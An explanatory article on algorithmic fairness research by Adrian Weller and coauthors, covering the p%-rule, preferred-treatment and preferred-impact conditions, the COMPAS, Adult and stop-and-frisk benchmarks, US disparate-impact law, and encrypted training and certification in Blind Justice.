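# Adrian Weller and collaborators' research on algorithmic fairness

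## How unfairness in a classifier is measured, and Weller's part in the research

Algorithmic fairness is the branch of machine learning that studies whether automated decisions disadvantage people by race, sex or a similar characteristic, and how to prevent this. It grew quickly in the 2010s, as lenders, employers and courts began relying on models trained on past cases. Adrian Weller, a machine learning researcher at the University of Cambridge, has worked with various coauthors, mostly on the practical questions of how to impose a fairness requirement on a model and how an outsider could check that the model meets it.

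### Twenty loan applications

In the usual example, a lender holds some *features* of each applicant, such as income and existing debts. For past borrowers it also holds a *label*, which records whether the person repaid. A *binary classifier* is a rule, learned from those past cases, that turns features into one of two answers, grant or refuse. The *sensitive attribute* is the characteristic, such as race or sex, that should not put anyone at a disadvantage in the decision. The usual notation is $x$ for the features, $y$ for the true label, $\hat{y}$ for the classifier's answer and $z$ for the sensitive attribute.

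Suppose ten people apply from group A and ten from group B. Six of the A applicants are creditworthy, and the classifier accepts five of them and one applicant who is not creditworthy. Four of the B applicants are creditworthy, and the classifier accepts three of them and nobody else.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 6/10 = 0.60 | 3/10 = 0.30 |
| True positive rate (creditworthy applicants who get the loan) | 5/6 = 0.83 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
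| False positive rate (uncreditworthy applicants who get it) | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0/6 = 0 |
| Overall error rate | 2/10 = 0.20 | 1/10 = 0.10 |

*Impact parity* means that all groups have the same acceptance rate:

$$P(\hat{y}=1 \mid z=A) = P(\hat{y}=1 \mid z=B).$$

Here the rates are 0.6 and 0.3, so the classifier has a *disparate impact*. Exact equality is hard to achieve on real data, and the common relaxation is the *p%-rule*, which requires the lower acceptance rate to be at least p% of the higher one. In *Fairness Constraints*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015) note that anti-discrimination statutes don't set a value for p, but that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has supported 80%, which is higher than the lender's ratio of 50%.

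*Treatment parity* means that the decision rule does not use the sensitive attribute $z$, or $P(\hat{y} \mid x, z) = P(\hat{y} \mid x)$. Violating it is called *disparate treatment*. To detect disparate treatment by a lender, someone has to examine the rule or find two applicants with identical features, one from each group, who got different answers, because acceptance counts alone can't settle the question.

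The error rates in the table belong to a younger notion. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, gave the name *disparate mistreatment* to a classifier whose mistakes fall unequally on different groups. It matters which mistakes one counts. Creditworthy people in group B are refused slightly more often than those in group A (a false negative rate of 0.25 against 0.17), and only group A has an undeserving applicant who got lucky, so on both counts A does better. Yet the overall error rate is twice as high in A. For loans, Zafar and colleagues suggest equalising false negatives, since those are the deserving people turned away. For pretrial detention they suggest false positives, the harmless people locked up. (With groups this small none of it would impress a statistician: the gap between 0.83 and 0.75 comes from one refused person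 on each side.)

A flawless classifier would accept six people from A and four from B. It would make no mistakes, so there would be no disparate mistreatment, but the acceptance ratio would still be only 67%. To reach 80%, the lender would have to make a deliberate mistake, either refusing one creditworthy person in A or lending to one uncreditworthy person in B. Impact parity and equal error rates are therefore different requirements, and which one is sensible depends largely on whether the labels can be trusted. If they can, Zafar and colleagues argue, unequal acceptance rates may have a legitimate explanation, and forcing them to be equal penalises qualified people. If the labels only record the decisions of prejudiced loan officers, error rates measured against them are worthless, and impact parity looks better.

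Lending falls between the two. Repayment is a matter of fact, but a lender can observe it only for people who got a loan. In practice, the lender in the example could not know that one of its seven refusals in group B was a mistake.

One can measure the share of uncreditworthy people who get loans, and also the share of loans that go to uncreditworthy people. Refusals can be measured in the same two ways. Zafar and colleagues cite results by Alexandra Chouldechova and by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues showing that an imperfect classifier cannot in general equalise all these measures across groups that differ in their true rate of positive labels, as A and B do.

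### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

Removing the group column from the training data guarantees treatment parity but does little for impact parity, because other features can reveal a person's group. Adel, Valera and colleagues (2019) note in *One-Network Adversarial Fairness* that an address can strongly indicate race. Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues (2018) point out in *Blind Justice* that data from the devices car insurers fit to record driving behaviour might easily stand in for characteristics the insurer never asked about. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training favours whatever predicts the label, and if group membership predicts the label, so will anything that tracks group membership.

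Besides stand-ins, past bias and differences in creditworthiness can make approval rates unequal. If loan officers used to refuse good applicants from group B, a model trained on their decisions will keep refusing people who resemble those applicants. In the example, 60% of A and 40% of B are creditworthy, so even a feature that measures creditworthiness accurately will lead the model to approve a larger share of A.

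Deleting the attribute also hides the problem. Each group measure above is a probability conditional on $z$, so neither a lender that never recorded $z$ nor its regulator can fill in the two columns of the table. But treatment parity restricts only the finished rule, so the attribute can still be used for measurement during training or in an audit. The method in *Fairness Constraints* uses the attribute to fit the classifier and then makes decisions without it. Kilbertus and colleagues go further and keep the attribute encrypted even during training.

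### The law behind the terms

Disparate treatment and disparate impact are terms from American discrimination law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and treating someone worse for one of those reasons is disparate treatment. The Supreme Court introduced the doctrine of disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma and certain test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more black workers than white ones, and the company could not show that the requirements were related to the work. The Court held that they violated the Act regardless of the company's intent, and Congress added the doctrine to the statute in 1991. An employer may still defend unequal results as a business necessity, but it must use the least unequal way of meeting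 that need.

The prohibitions on disparate treatment and disparate impact can conflict. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few minority candidates would have advanced. The Supreme Court ruled that this was itself disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise have lost a disparate-impact case.

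Federal agencies have largely abandoned disparate impact liability. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, told them to eliminate it as far as the law allows and to give its enforcement low priority. The Education Department rescinded its rule in July 2026 and will treat a school policy as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ended its own enforcement in August, bringing it in line with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator of consumer lending. One of the country's oldest civil rights groups is challenging the Bureau's rollback of its fair-lending rules in court, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over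 Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

The EEOC, the source of the 80% figure, has submitted a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on disparate impact in hiring for White House review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The commission also voted to publish a proposal that would end the reports in which employers disclose the demographics of their workforce, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*. The second proposal may matter more for measurement.

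None of this repeals the 1991 statute, under which private plaintiffs can still sue, and British and EU law separately prohibit "indirect discrimination". According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the FTC's stated reason is that the doctrine effectively requires companies to make decisions based on race. This is partly a technical claim. It fits a lender who reaches 80% by setting a lower bar for group B, but it fits less well a lender who trains with the group column and then decides without it. No formula can determine whether such training already counts as deciding by race, so that is a question for courts.

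### Three datasets and their faults

Researchers in this field test their methods on the same handful of public datasets. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) used three of them in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*. The first, COMPAS, was compiled by the newsroom ProPublica and is named after a commercial risk score used in American courts. The task is to predict whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. The second, Adult, is an extract from the 1994 US census, used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The third consists of New York police records of people stopped and searched in 2012 on suspicion of carrying a weapon, used to predict whether they had one.

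| Dataset | Favourable label | Groups | Records | Share with favourable label | Ratio of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Does not reoffend | Black / white | 5,278 | 48% / 61% | 78% |
| Adult | Earns over $50,000 | Women / men | 45,222 | 11% / 31% | 36% |
| Stop-and-frisk, after balancing | Has no weapon | Black / white | 5,832 | 57% / 17% | 29% |

The last column gives the p%-rule score of a perfectly accurate classifier. It would fail the 80% test on all three datasets, narrowly on COMPAS and badly on the others. Any method that enforces impact parity on these data must therefore lose some measured accuracy. How much that matters depends on how far the labels can be trusted.

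Fairness measures have limited value on COMPAS because "reoffended" in practice means that the police arrested the person again, and arrests depend on where the police look. In 2022, Butcher, Robinson and colleagues, including Weller, compared police records of marijuana offences with survey data. They report in their abstract, on the University of Cambridge's *Fairness* page, that differences in how often people use the drug cannot alone explain the racial disparities in arrests. Where and how often people buy it explains some of the rest. In the same year, Zilka, Butcher and Weller criticised researchers for often using COMPAS without properly considering its context, and published datasheets for 15 criminal justice datasets to help correct this. Bao, Zhou and colleagues were harsher in *It's COMPASlicated* (2021), arguing that measurement bias in such risk-assessment data makes good benchmark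 scores a poor guide to fairness in real courts. Matias Barenstein found in 2019 that ProPublica had applied its two-year cutoff to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did, which inflated the reoffending rate.

The main criticism of the Adult dataset is *Retiring Adult* (2021), by Ding, Hardt and colleagues. They objected above all to the dataset's $50,000 income threshold, which has no particular meaning and was high for 1994 (only 11% of the women in the data earned more). When they changed the threshold, the measured disparities changed, as did the accuracy that appeared to be lost by removing them. They built replacement tasks from more recent census surveys.

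In the original 84,869 stop-and-frisk records, police found a weapon on 15% of the white people they stopped and 3% of the black people. The shares without a weapon were thus 85% and 97%, a ratio of 88%, which passes the 80% test. But a classifier trained on these records can predict "no weapon" every time and be right 97% of the time. To prevent this, Zafar and colleagues discarded most of the no-weapon records until the two classes were equal in size, and the ratio fell to 29%. Much of the disparity that a fairness method then has to correct comes from this balancing. The disparity also runs in an unexpected direction, as Zafar and colleagues acknowledge, because a classifier trained without fairness constraints favours black pedestrians. The likelier injustice is that police stopped black people on much weaker grounds, which is hard to correct with data that cover only people who were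 stopped.

### Weller and the people who led the work

Weller previously worked in a more mathematical area of the field. Almost all the publications up to 2016 listed on the University of Cambridge's *Adrian Weller* (2026) page are about approximate inference in graphical models, and the first full conference paper on fairness listed there is the 2017 paper with Zafar. Weller earlier held senior positions in finance, and is now a Director of Research at Cambridge and head of Safe and Ethical AI at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI.

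Other people led the three papers that contain most of the technical work. Muhammad Bilal Zafar, then at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, is first author of the 2017 paper, which replaces equality between groups with the condition that each group prefers its own outcomes. Zafar and the same three Max Planck coauthors had already published the work on disparate mistreatment and the p%-rule without Weller. Niki Kilbertus, of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and Cambridge, is first and corresponding author of *Blind Justice*. Tameem Adel of Cambridge is first author of *One-Network Adversarial Fairness*, which trains a neural network so that its internal representation reveals little about group membership. Weller is listed last on all three, a position that by convention often goes to a senior researcher, but author order does not show who had the idea, did the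 proofs or wrote the code.

Judging by the abstracts that the University of Cambridge has collected, Weller and his collaborators' research extends beyond classifier training. Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues (2018) surveyed 576 people about which features a court's risk tool may fairly use, and found considerable disagreement. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018) used inequality indices from economics to compare how unfair two algorithms are, and showed that reducing only the gap between groups can increase overall unfairness. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) calculated how much hidden common causes can undermine *counterfactual fairness*, the requirement that a prediction would have been the same if the person's sensitive attribute had been different. Von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2022) asked whether *recourse*, the steps a rejected applicant could take to be accepted,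 is equally achievable for different groups, taking into account how changing one feature changes others.

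## Choosing the requirement: equal outcomes, or outcomes each group prefers

In the earlier example, a lender with a perfect classifier could equalise the acceptance rates by refusing two of the creditworthy people in group A. The lender would lose two good customers, and nobody in group B would benefit. In their 2017 paper with Weller, Zafar and colleagues argue that parity is too strict in cases like this, because every group might prefer a less equal alternative. They propose two conditions that compare what a group gets with what the same group would get under a different rule.

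### Two conditions borrowed from economics

Both conditions use *group benefit*, $B_z(\theta)$, the share of group $z$ that classifier $\theta$ would put in the favourable class. The classifier can be one used for a different group. For example, $B_A(\theta_B)$ is the share of group A that would get loans if everyone in A applied as a member of B.

*Preferred treatment* concerns group-conditional classifiers, which apply a separate rule $\theta_z$ to each group. No group may stand to gain by switching to another group's rule:

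$$B_z(\theta_z) \ge B_z(\theta_{z'}) \quad \text{for all groups } z, z'.$$

*Preferred impact* compares a classifier with a given classifier $\theta^{\text{par}}$ that has impact parity. Every group must receive at least as many favourable decisions as it would there:

$$B_z(\theta) \ge B_z(\theta^{\text{par}}) \quad \text{for every group } z.$$

The first condition comes from fair division, where economists call a division of goods *envy-free* if nobody prefers someone else's share. The second draws on John Nash's bargaining problem. Two parties negotiate over extra resources, and if they can't agree, each gets a fixed allocation, the *disagreement point*. Here the disagreement point is the parity classifier, and the groups accept another classifier only if neither likes it less.

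Each condition relaxes a form of parity. A single rule for everyone satisfies preferred treatment, because each group would fare the same under the other group's rule. An impact-parity classifier satisfies preferred impact when it is itself the baseline for comparison. Each condition therefore allows a larger set of classifiers than parity does, and the most accurate classifier in the larger set is at least as accurate as the best one under parity. Zafar and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary population in which one feature predicts the label well for women and another predicts it well for men. The most accurate single rule refuses every man. Separate rules are more accurate, and they give both groups more favourable decisions than the parity classifier does.

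In the same example, however, the single rule that refuses every man also satisfies preferred treatment, because the men have no other rule to prefer. The condition therefore constrains a lender that uses separate rules for each group, but not one that deletes the group column and relies on stand-ins for it.

Preferred impact does set a floor, but the height of the floor depends on the parity classifier one starts from. Suppose again that the lender can tell exactly who is creditworthy. It could accept four, five or six people from each group, and all three choices have impact parity and involve two mistakes:

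| Parity classifier accepts, from each group | Its mistakes | Fewest mistakes possible under preferred impact |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0 (accept 6 from A, 4 from B) |
| 5 | 2 | 1 (accept 6 from A, 5 from B) |
| 6 | 2 | 2 (accept 6 from each) |

A lender that wants a low baseline can pick the first row. Refusing every applicant also satisfies impact parity, and any classifier is at least as good for every group as that. Zafar and colleagues sensibly start from a parity classifier trained for accuracy, but accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the three rows here. Someone has to choose the baseline on other grounds, and an auditor should ask how they chose it.

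### Training, and how the proxy can fail

Ideally one would maximise the number of correct decisions while counting the favourable ones on each side of the inequality. Such counts jump when a person crosses the decision boundary and are flat everywhere else, which makes the problem very hard to solve. Zafar and colleagues therefore replace both counts with smoother quantities. For accuracy they use the loss from logistic regression, a standard method that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. For favourable decisions they use a proxy constraint that adds up $\max(0, \text{score})$, where the score $\theta_z^\top x$ is positive for people the rule accepts. For preferred treatment, the program is

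$$\min_{\{\theta_z\}} \; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y,z)} \log p(y \mid x, \theta_z) + \sum_z \lambda_z \lVert\theta_z\rVert^2$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \sum_{x \in D_z} \max(0, \theta_z^\top x) \;\ge\; \sum_{x \in D_z} \max(0, \theta_{z'}^\top x) \quad \text{for all } z, z',$$

where $D_z$ is the training data for group $z$ and the terms in $\lambda_z$ discourage large weights. For preferred impact, the right-hand side uses the given parity classifier and is just a number that one can compute in advance.

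Both sides of the constraint are convex (bowl-shaped) functions of the weights, but requiring one to exceed the other makes the problem non-convex, a type known as a *convex-concave program*. The usual heuristic replaces the left-hand side with a straight-line approximation at the current solution, solves the resulting easier problem, and repeats. This is fast and often works well, but it may not find the best solution.

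The proxy measures how far people are above the boundary, whereas the requirement concerns how many people are above it. Suppose four members of a group score +4, −1, −1 and −1 under their own rule, and +1, +1, +1 and −1 under the other group's rule. The positive scores sum to 4 and 3, so the constraint holds. But their own rule accepts one of them and the other rule would accept three, a benefit of 0.25 against 0.75, which violates preferred treatment. If the two rules are swapped, the proxy rejects them even though this group now does better under its own rule. Doubling every weight in a rule also doubles its sum without changing any decisions. The logistic loss and the penalty on large weights discourage this but don't rule it out. The usual proxy for the p%-rule has a similar weakness.

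Zafar and colleagues partly guarded against this. When they chose the penalty strengths $\lambda_z$ on real data, they counted actual decisions on held-out records and treated a constraint as satisfied only if the benefit came within 90% of the required value and within 0.03 of it. That check would catch the example above. Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019) report in *Fairness without Harm* that classifiers trained this way can violate groups' preferences even on the training data, though they use a different test, in which a group prefers the classifier with fewer errors. Anyone who uses the method should count the actual decisions after training.

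### What the relaxation gained in tests

Zafar and colleagues first used synthetic data. For the main test, they generated 20,000 points with two features each and made group membership closely correlated with the label. In a second test, with 4,000 points, straight boundaries could not separate the classes, so they used a support vector machine, a classifier that can draw curved boundaries.

| Classifier | Accuracy, straight boundaries | Accuracy, curved boundaries |
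|---|---|---|
| Separate rules, no fairness constraint | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| One rule with equal acceptance rates | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Preferred treatment | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Preferred impact | 0.76 | 0.84 |

About half the labels are positive, so the parity classifier's accuracy of 0.57 is only slightly better than guessing. Preferred treatment barely reduced accuracy in the main test because there was little envy to remove. Without constraints, group 0 had a benefit of 0.16 and would have had 0.20 under group 1's rule. A small shift in the boundaries removed this envy, but a large disparity remained, with benefits of 0.20 for group 0 and 0.84 for group 1.

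The preferred-impact classifier did more for group 0 than the parity classifier did. To equalise acceptance, the parity classifier had accepted undeserving people in group 0 and refused deserving people in group 1. The preferred-impact classifier made only the first kind of mistake. For a lender, that mistake leads to defaults, which may cost far more than lost customers, but accuracy counts both mistakes equally. The preferred-impact classifier also failed preferred treatment, because group 1 had a benefit of 0.86 but would have had 0.96 under group 0's rule. Imposing both conditions fixed this at about the same accuracy.

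The comparison somewhat favors the new conditions. The parity classifier has to use one rule for everyone and accept equal shares of each group, while the classifiers it is compared with can use separate rules. Zafar and colleagues did not test separate rules with equal acceptance rates, so it is unclear how much of the gain from 0.57 to 0.76 comes from dropping the equal-rates requirement and how much from letting the classifier use group membership.

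Weller and his collaborators averaged their results over five random splits of the COMPAS, Adult and stop-and-frisk data. When each group had its own unconstrained rule, at least one group in every dataset would have received better outcomes under another group's rule. Preferred treatment removed this problem and was about as accurate as the unconstrained classifier. Preferred impact was more accurate than parity on all three datasets, with the largest gain on stop-and-frisk, where balancing the data had increased the disparity between groups.

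On the Adult dataset, the classifier trained to satisfy both conditions was slightly less accurate than the parity classifier. The parity classifier is a single rule with impact parity, so it already satisfies both conditions, and the best classifier that satisfies both must be at least as accurate. The shortfall must therefore come from training. Zafar and colleagues suggest that part of it comes from splitting the data, since each group's rule is trained only on that group's records. That is plausible, but Adult is by far the largest of the three datasets, and the same combination beat parity on the two small ones. The solver may have stopped at a poor solution.

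### Individuals, the law and equality as a goal

A group can prefer its own rule even if some of its members would do better under the other one. In *Envy-Free Classification*, Balcan, Dick and colleagues (2019) object to group conditions in general because a result that is acceptable on average can be clearly unfair to a particular person. They want envy-freeness for individuals, meaning that nobody should prefer the outcome, or the lottery over outcomes, that the classifier assigns to someone else. Their example is credit card advertising, where people want different cards and a card with a worse interest rate may have rewards that suit the person who is shown it. They also prove that a reasonably simple classifier that is envy-free on a modest sample will be nearly envy-free on the whole population, but that without a limit on the classifier's complexity, the sample may have to be exponentially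 large.

Balcan and colleagues say, however, that this does not replace the 2017 conditions. When there are two outcomes and everyone prefers the same one, such as getting a loan or bail, individual envy-freeness would force the classifier to give every applicant the same chance of it. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026) contains a narrower result, that individual fairness rules out envy among people in the same category of some relevant attribute. For loans, the attribute might be creditworthiness, and the lender could then refuse everyone who lacks it. But the lender would have to know who is creditworthy, which is what it is trying to predict.

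Zafar and colleagues acknowledged the problem and left individual preferences to future work. Extending the requirement to individuals, so that every member of a group does at least as well under their own group's rule as under the other's, gives up most of what the relaxation gained. If a man and a woman have identical features, each rule treats them alike. Since each of them must do at least as well under their own group's rule, the two rules have to agree about them. If every combination of features occurs in both groups, the rules must agree everywhere, which brings back treatment parity.

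In the United States, the law is a more immediate obstacle to using separate rules. The 1991 amendments to Title VII forbid employers to use different cutoff scores for different groups on employment tests, and a hiring classifier with a separate rule for each group closely resembles this practice. Zafar and colleagues reply that preferred treatment should not attract the charge of "reverse discrimination", because no group would be better off under another's rule. This answers a complaint made on behalf of a group, but it is a weaker defense against an individual applicant who can show that the other group's rule would have accepted them and that they were denied that rule only because of their race or sex.

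Weller later addressed the legal question in *Machine Learning and the Meaning of Equal Treatment* (Simons, Adams Bhatti and Weller, 2021). The paper works through a hypothetical discrimination suit against Facebook and concludes that interpreting equal treatment as blindness to race can prevent institutions from using machine learning to reduce racial inequality. It compares three policies. The law could keep requiring blindness, even where models then compound existing disadvantage. It could list a narrow set of domains in which institutions may use protected characteristics to reduce unequal outcomes. Or it could impose a positive duty on institutions to consider how best to advance equality, and let them use those characteristics to do it. The paper argues for changing the legal interpretation of equal treatment, so it partly concedes the objection.

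The California Law Review article *Race-Aware Algorithms* defends more of the existing practice. It argues that scholars too readily assume that taking race into account is discrimination that needs an affirmative-action defence, when courts already accept some race-conscious steps as lawful. This argument seems more useful to someone who consults race while building a model than to someone whose finished model applies a different formula to each race. Thomas, Zilka and colleagues, including Weller, proposed a third route in 2021, according to an abstract listed by the University of Cambridge. Their classifier would accept, reject or flag each candidate, with the flag marking people eligible for "positive action", the voluntary steps that discrimination law permits on behalf of under-represented groups.

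Some people will reject this approach because they want equality, and it can allow a classifier to accept 60% of one group and 40% of another. Zafar and colleagues concede that parity may be the right goal in some settings. Ustun and colleagues give hiring and sentencing as examples, because unequal treatment or results there can amount to wrongful discrimination. And where the labels reflect past prejudice, part of the accuracy that preferred impact recovers is only accuracy at reproducing that prejudice.

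### When more accuracy is what a group wants

In medicine a positive prediction may be bad news, so the share of positive decisions is a poor measure of benefit. Ustun and colleagues assume that each group wants the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes about its own members. They give each group its own classifier and require it to be at least as accurate for that group as a pooled classifier that ignores membership (*rationality*) and as any other group's classifier (*envy-freeness*).

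They give an example with two groups in which the same symptoms point to opposite diagnoses. Separate classifiers are wrong 33% of the time in each group. A pooled classifier, trained on data with slightly more people from the first group, uses the rule that is best for the first group and worst for the second. Requiring the pooled classifier to be equally accurate for both groups makes it wrong 50% of the time for each. In *What is Fair?*, Balashankar, Lees and colleagues (2019) also criticise lowering accuracy to make it equal. In their synthetic example, the best classifier with equal accuracy is right 60% of the time for each of two groups, while an unequal one is right 71% of the time for one group and 63% for the other.

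If each group is assigned the classifier that makes the fewest errors on its training data, both conditions hold on that data, because no other classifier of the same type makes fewer errors there. For new patients, the guarantee depends on the amount of data, and halving the margin by which a group prefers its classifier quadruples the number of people needed. Ustun and colleagues therefore split the population by one attribute at a time and use held-out data to discard splits that leave some group worse off.

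Ordinary practice often fails these conditions. In *When Personalization Harms Performance*, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) trained clinical models with and without attributes such as age and sex on six datasets. With the most common technique, logistic regression with a simple indicator for each attribute, at least one group's error rate violated the conditions by a statistically significant margin on four of the six. On sleep apnoea, adding age and sex cut the overall training error from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised it from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60. In a study of 2,066 patients with acute kidney injury, a model that used race and sex did worse for black men and for men in the "other" race category than one that used neither. Men in the "other" category would have had an error rate 5.6 percentage points lower if they had reported any other race. No single training technique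 avoided such harms on every dataset. Suriyakumar and colleagues propose checking each group and giving any group that loses out the predictions of a model that serves it better.

Testing whether every group benefits quickly gets harder as attributes are added, because $k$ yes-or-no attributes define $2^k$ groups. With 10,000 records and ten attributes, the average group has fewer than ten people. *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (2025) derives a lower bound on how often any such test must err, and the bound rises as the groups shrink. A developer who adds attributes to serve small groups better may therefore be unable to tell whether those groups benefited.

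Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, avoid using sensitive attributes. Their method learns to sort people into groups from their other features, while training a classifier for each group to do better for that group than the pooled classifier or any other group's classifier. On a German credit dataset, its accuracy was 74.2%, compared with 70.7% for one pooled classifier and 65.9% for separate classifiers for men and women. On the Adult dataset, separate classifiers by race also did slightly worse than a pooled one, at 80.7% against 81.3%, which gives some support to Zafar and colleagues' explanation for their disappointing result there. But the learned groups are whichever ones the algorithm finds useful, so a regulator can't use a guarantee that each group prefers its own classifier on average to judge how women or black applicants fare, unless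 someone measures those groups too.

### Which inputs people consider fair

The conditions so far apply to a classifier's decisions, but people also care what information is used to make them. A defendant might object to a court considering a parent's convictions, even if acceptance rates were equal across groups. Researchers call fairness in the choice of this information *procedural fairness*, and Weller worked on it with Nina Grgić-Hlača in two papers from 2018.

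The first paper, also written with Zafar and Krishna Gummadi, turned people's moral judgments into a criterion for choosing features. The team asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, whether it was fair to use particular features, then searched for sets of features that scored well on both fairness and accuracy. Although even 20 features have over a million subsets, the search was fast because the measures are *submodular*, meaning roughly that each added feature matters less the more features one already has. On the two datasets they tried, procedural fairness only slightly reduced the fairness of outcomes, but some loss of accuracy was unavoidable, as one would expect when a classifier has fewer inputs.

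In the second paper, the survey of 576 people about a court's risk tool, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues studied why people object to a feature. They proposed eight properties that people might consider, including whether the feature is relevant to the decision, whether it can be measured reliably, and whether the person being assessed had any choice about it. They could predict with over 85% accuracy whether a respondent would call a feature fair to use, based on how that respondent rated it on the eight properties.

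The prediction uses each respondent's own ratings, so it is compatible with the considerable disagreement the researchers also found. If people's verdicts follow from their ratings this closely, much of the disagreement probably lies in the ratings. Some of that disagreement is factual. Two people who differ over whether a feature predicts reoffending could look at data, which a court could publish. A dispute over whether someone chose the neighbourhood they live in is harder to settle with data.

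A court can use such surveys to learn which inputs people will consider illegitimate, and a designer can reasonably drop a feature that most people object to and that adds little accuracy. The remaining features may still be harmful. A respondent may approve of a feature because it seems relevant, without knowing that it also reveals race, and a majority may approve of a feature that burdens a minority. Paid online workers may also answer differently from defendants, so a court that wanted to defend its tool as publicly acceptable would have to survey the people it judges as well.

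## Training and certifying a model without reading sensitive attributes

Every group measure described so far requires data on who belongs to which group. Applicants may not want to give a lender that information, especially if they suspect the lender would use it against them, and the law may forbid the lender to keep it. In *Blind Justice*, Kilbertus and colleagues propose that a lender and a regulator work together on encrypted group data that neither can read. This lets them check a model for disparate impact or train one that avoids it.

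A simpler approach, which coauthor Michael Veale suggested with Reuben Binns in 2017, is to let a trusted third party hold the data. But applicants would then have to trust that party's security as well as its intentions, and the lender would have to show it the model, which may be a trade secret.

### Three tasks and who sees what

*Blind Justice* calls the people affected by the decisions *users*. The *modeler* owns the classifier and wants to keep it secret. The *regulator*, perhaps a data protection authority, wants to be sure the classifier meets a fairness condition. Each user's web browser splits the sensitive attribute into two parts that are meaningless on their own, and sends one to the modeler and the other to the regulator.

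Users send their other data unencrypted, and the recipient depends on the task. To certify a finished model, the regulator receives the ordinary features and labels, the modeler supplies the model, and both learn from a joint computation whether the model passes. To train a fair model, the modeler receives the ordinary data, and the joint computation produces a model that meets the fairness condition and that only the modeler can read.

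A modeler could obtain a certificate for one model and then use another, so individual decisions also need to be verified. During certification, the regulator receives a *cryptographic hash* of the model, a short string computed from its weights. Changing any weight almost certainly changes the string, and nobody can feasibly recover the weights from it. If a user disputes a refusal, the modeler has to enter a model into a new joint computation, which checks that the model's hash matches the certificate and then runs the model on the user's features. If the result differs from the decision the user received, the modeler must have used a different model for that decision.

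### Splitting a secret in two

The underlying technique is secure multi-party computation, and its basic step is *additive secret sharing*. To share an attribute $z$, the user picks a random number $r$, sends $r$ to the regulator and sends $z - r$ to the modeler. The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number, as on a clock. *Blind Justice* uses $2^{64}$, but 16 is enough to show how it works:

| | $z$ | $r$ | Modeler gets $z - r$ | Regulator gets $r$ |
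|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 1 | 11 | 6 | 11 |
| User 2 | 0 | 5 | 11 | 5 |
| Sum, modulo 16 | 1 | | 1 | 0 |

The modeler can't learn anything about User 1 from its 6, which could come from $z = 1$ and $r = 11$ or from $z = 0$ and $r = 10$. Both values of $r$ are equally likely. To count the members of the group, each party adds up its own column, and they combine the results, 1 and 0. They learn that one of the two users belongs to the group, but not which one.

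If the total had been 2, they would have learned both users' attributes. Secret sharing protects the inputs, but the output can still reveal people's attributes if the group is small. Kilbertus and colleagues treat attacks that try to recover people's data from a trained model as a separate problem.

Multiplication takes more work, because neither party can multiply two shared numbers alone. In advance, the parties prepare shares of a *multiplication triple*: two random numbers $a$ and $b$, and their product $c$. To multiply shared values $x$ and $y$, they reveal to each other only $e = x - a$ and $f = y - b$, which the random numbers make meaningless. Since

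$$xy = ef + fa + eb + c,$$

each party can now compute its own share of the product. Every multiplication uses up a triple, and training needs a great many of them, but the parties can prepare these overnight because the triples don't depend on the data.

### Training under encryption

The fairness condition in the experiments is the p%-rule, which Kilbertus and colleagues enforce through the proxy constraint from *Fairness Constraints*:

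$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (z_i - \bar z)\,\theta^\top x_i\right| \le c.$$

The expression inside the bars is the covariance between group membership and the classifier's score. It equals $\bar z(1-\bar z)$ times the difference between the two groups' average scores, so a small $c$ keeps those averages close. Acceptance rates can still differ when the averages are equal. If one group's scores are +3, −1, −1 and −1 and the other's are +1, +1, +1 and −3, both groups average zero, but the classifier accepts one person from the first group and three from the second.

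Computers normally do these calculations in *floating-point* arithmetic, which moves the decimal point to suit the size of each number. Under encryption, multiplying two such numbers took more than 15 milliseconds. The Adult test used 16,384 records with 51 features each, so scoring every record once would have taken about three and a half hours. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore used *fixed-point* numbers, with 16 binary digits before the point and 16 after it.

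The standard solver works poorly with fixed-point numbers because it repeatedly estimates the problem's curvature. This involves dividing by quantities that may be tiny, so results easily become too large or too small to represent. The replacement is plain gradient descent with a *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda$, which sets the size of the penalty for violating the constraint. Training alternates between changing the weights to reduce the prediction loss plus the penalty, and raising $\lambda$ while the model violates the constraint.

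Logistic regression also needs the sigmoid, the S-shaped curve that turns a score into a probability. The sigmoid is slow to compute under encryption, so the researchers replaced it with three straight pieces: 0 for scores below −½, 1 for scores above ½, and the score plus ½ in between. Division was also too slow, so they chose batch and dataset sizes that are powers of two, which let the program divide by shifting binary digits. To get those sizes, they had to discard some records.

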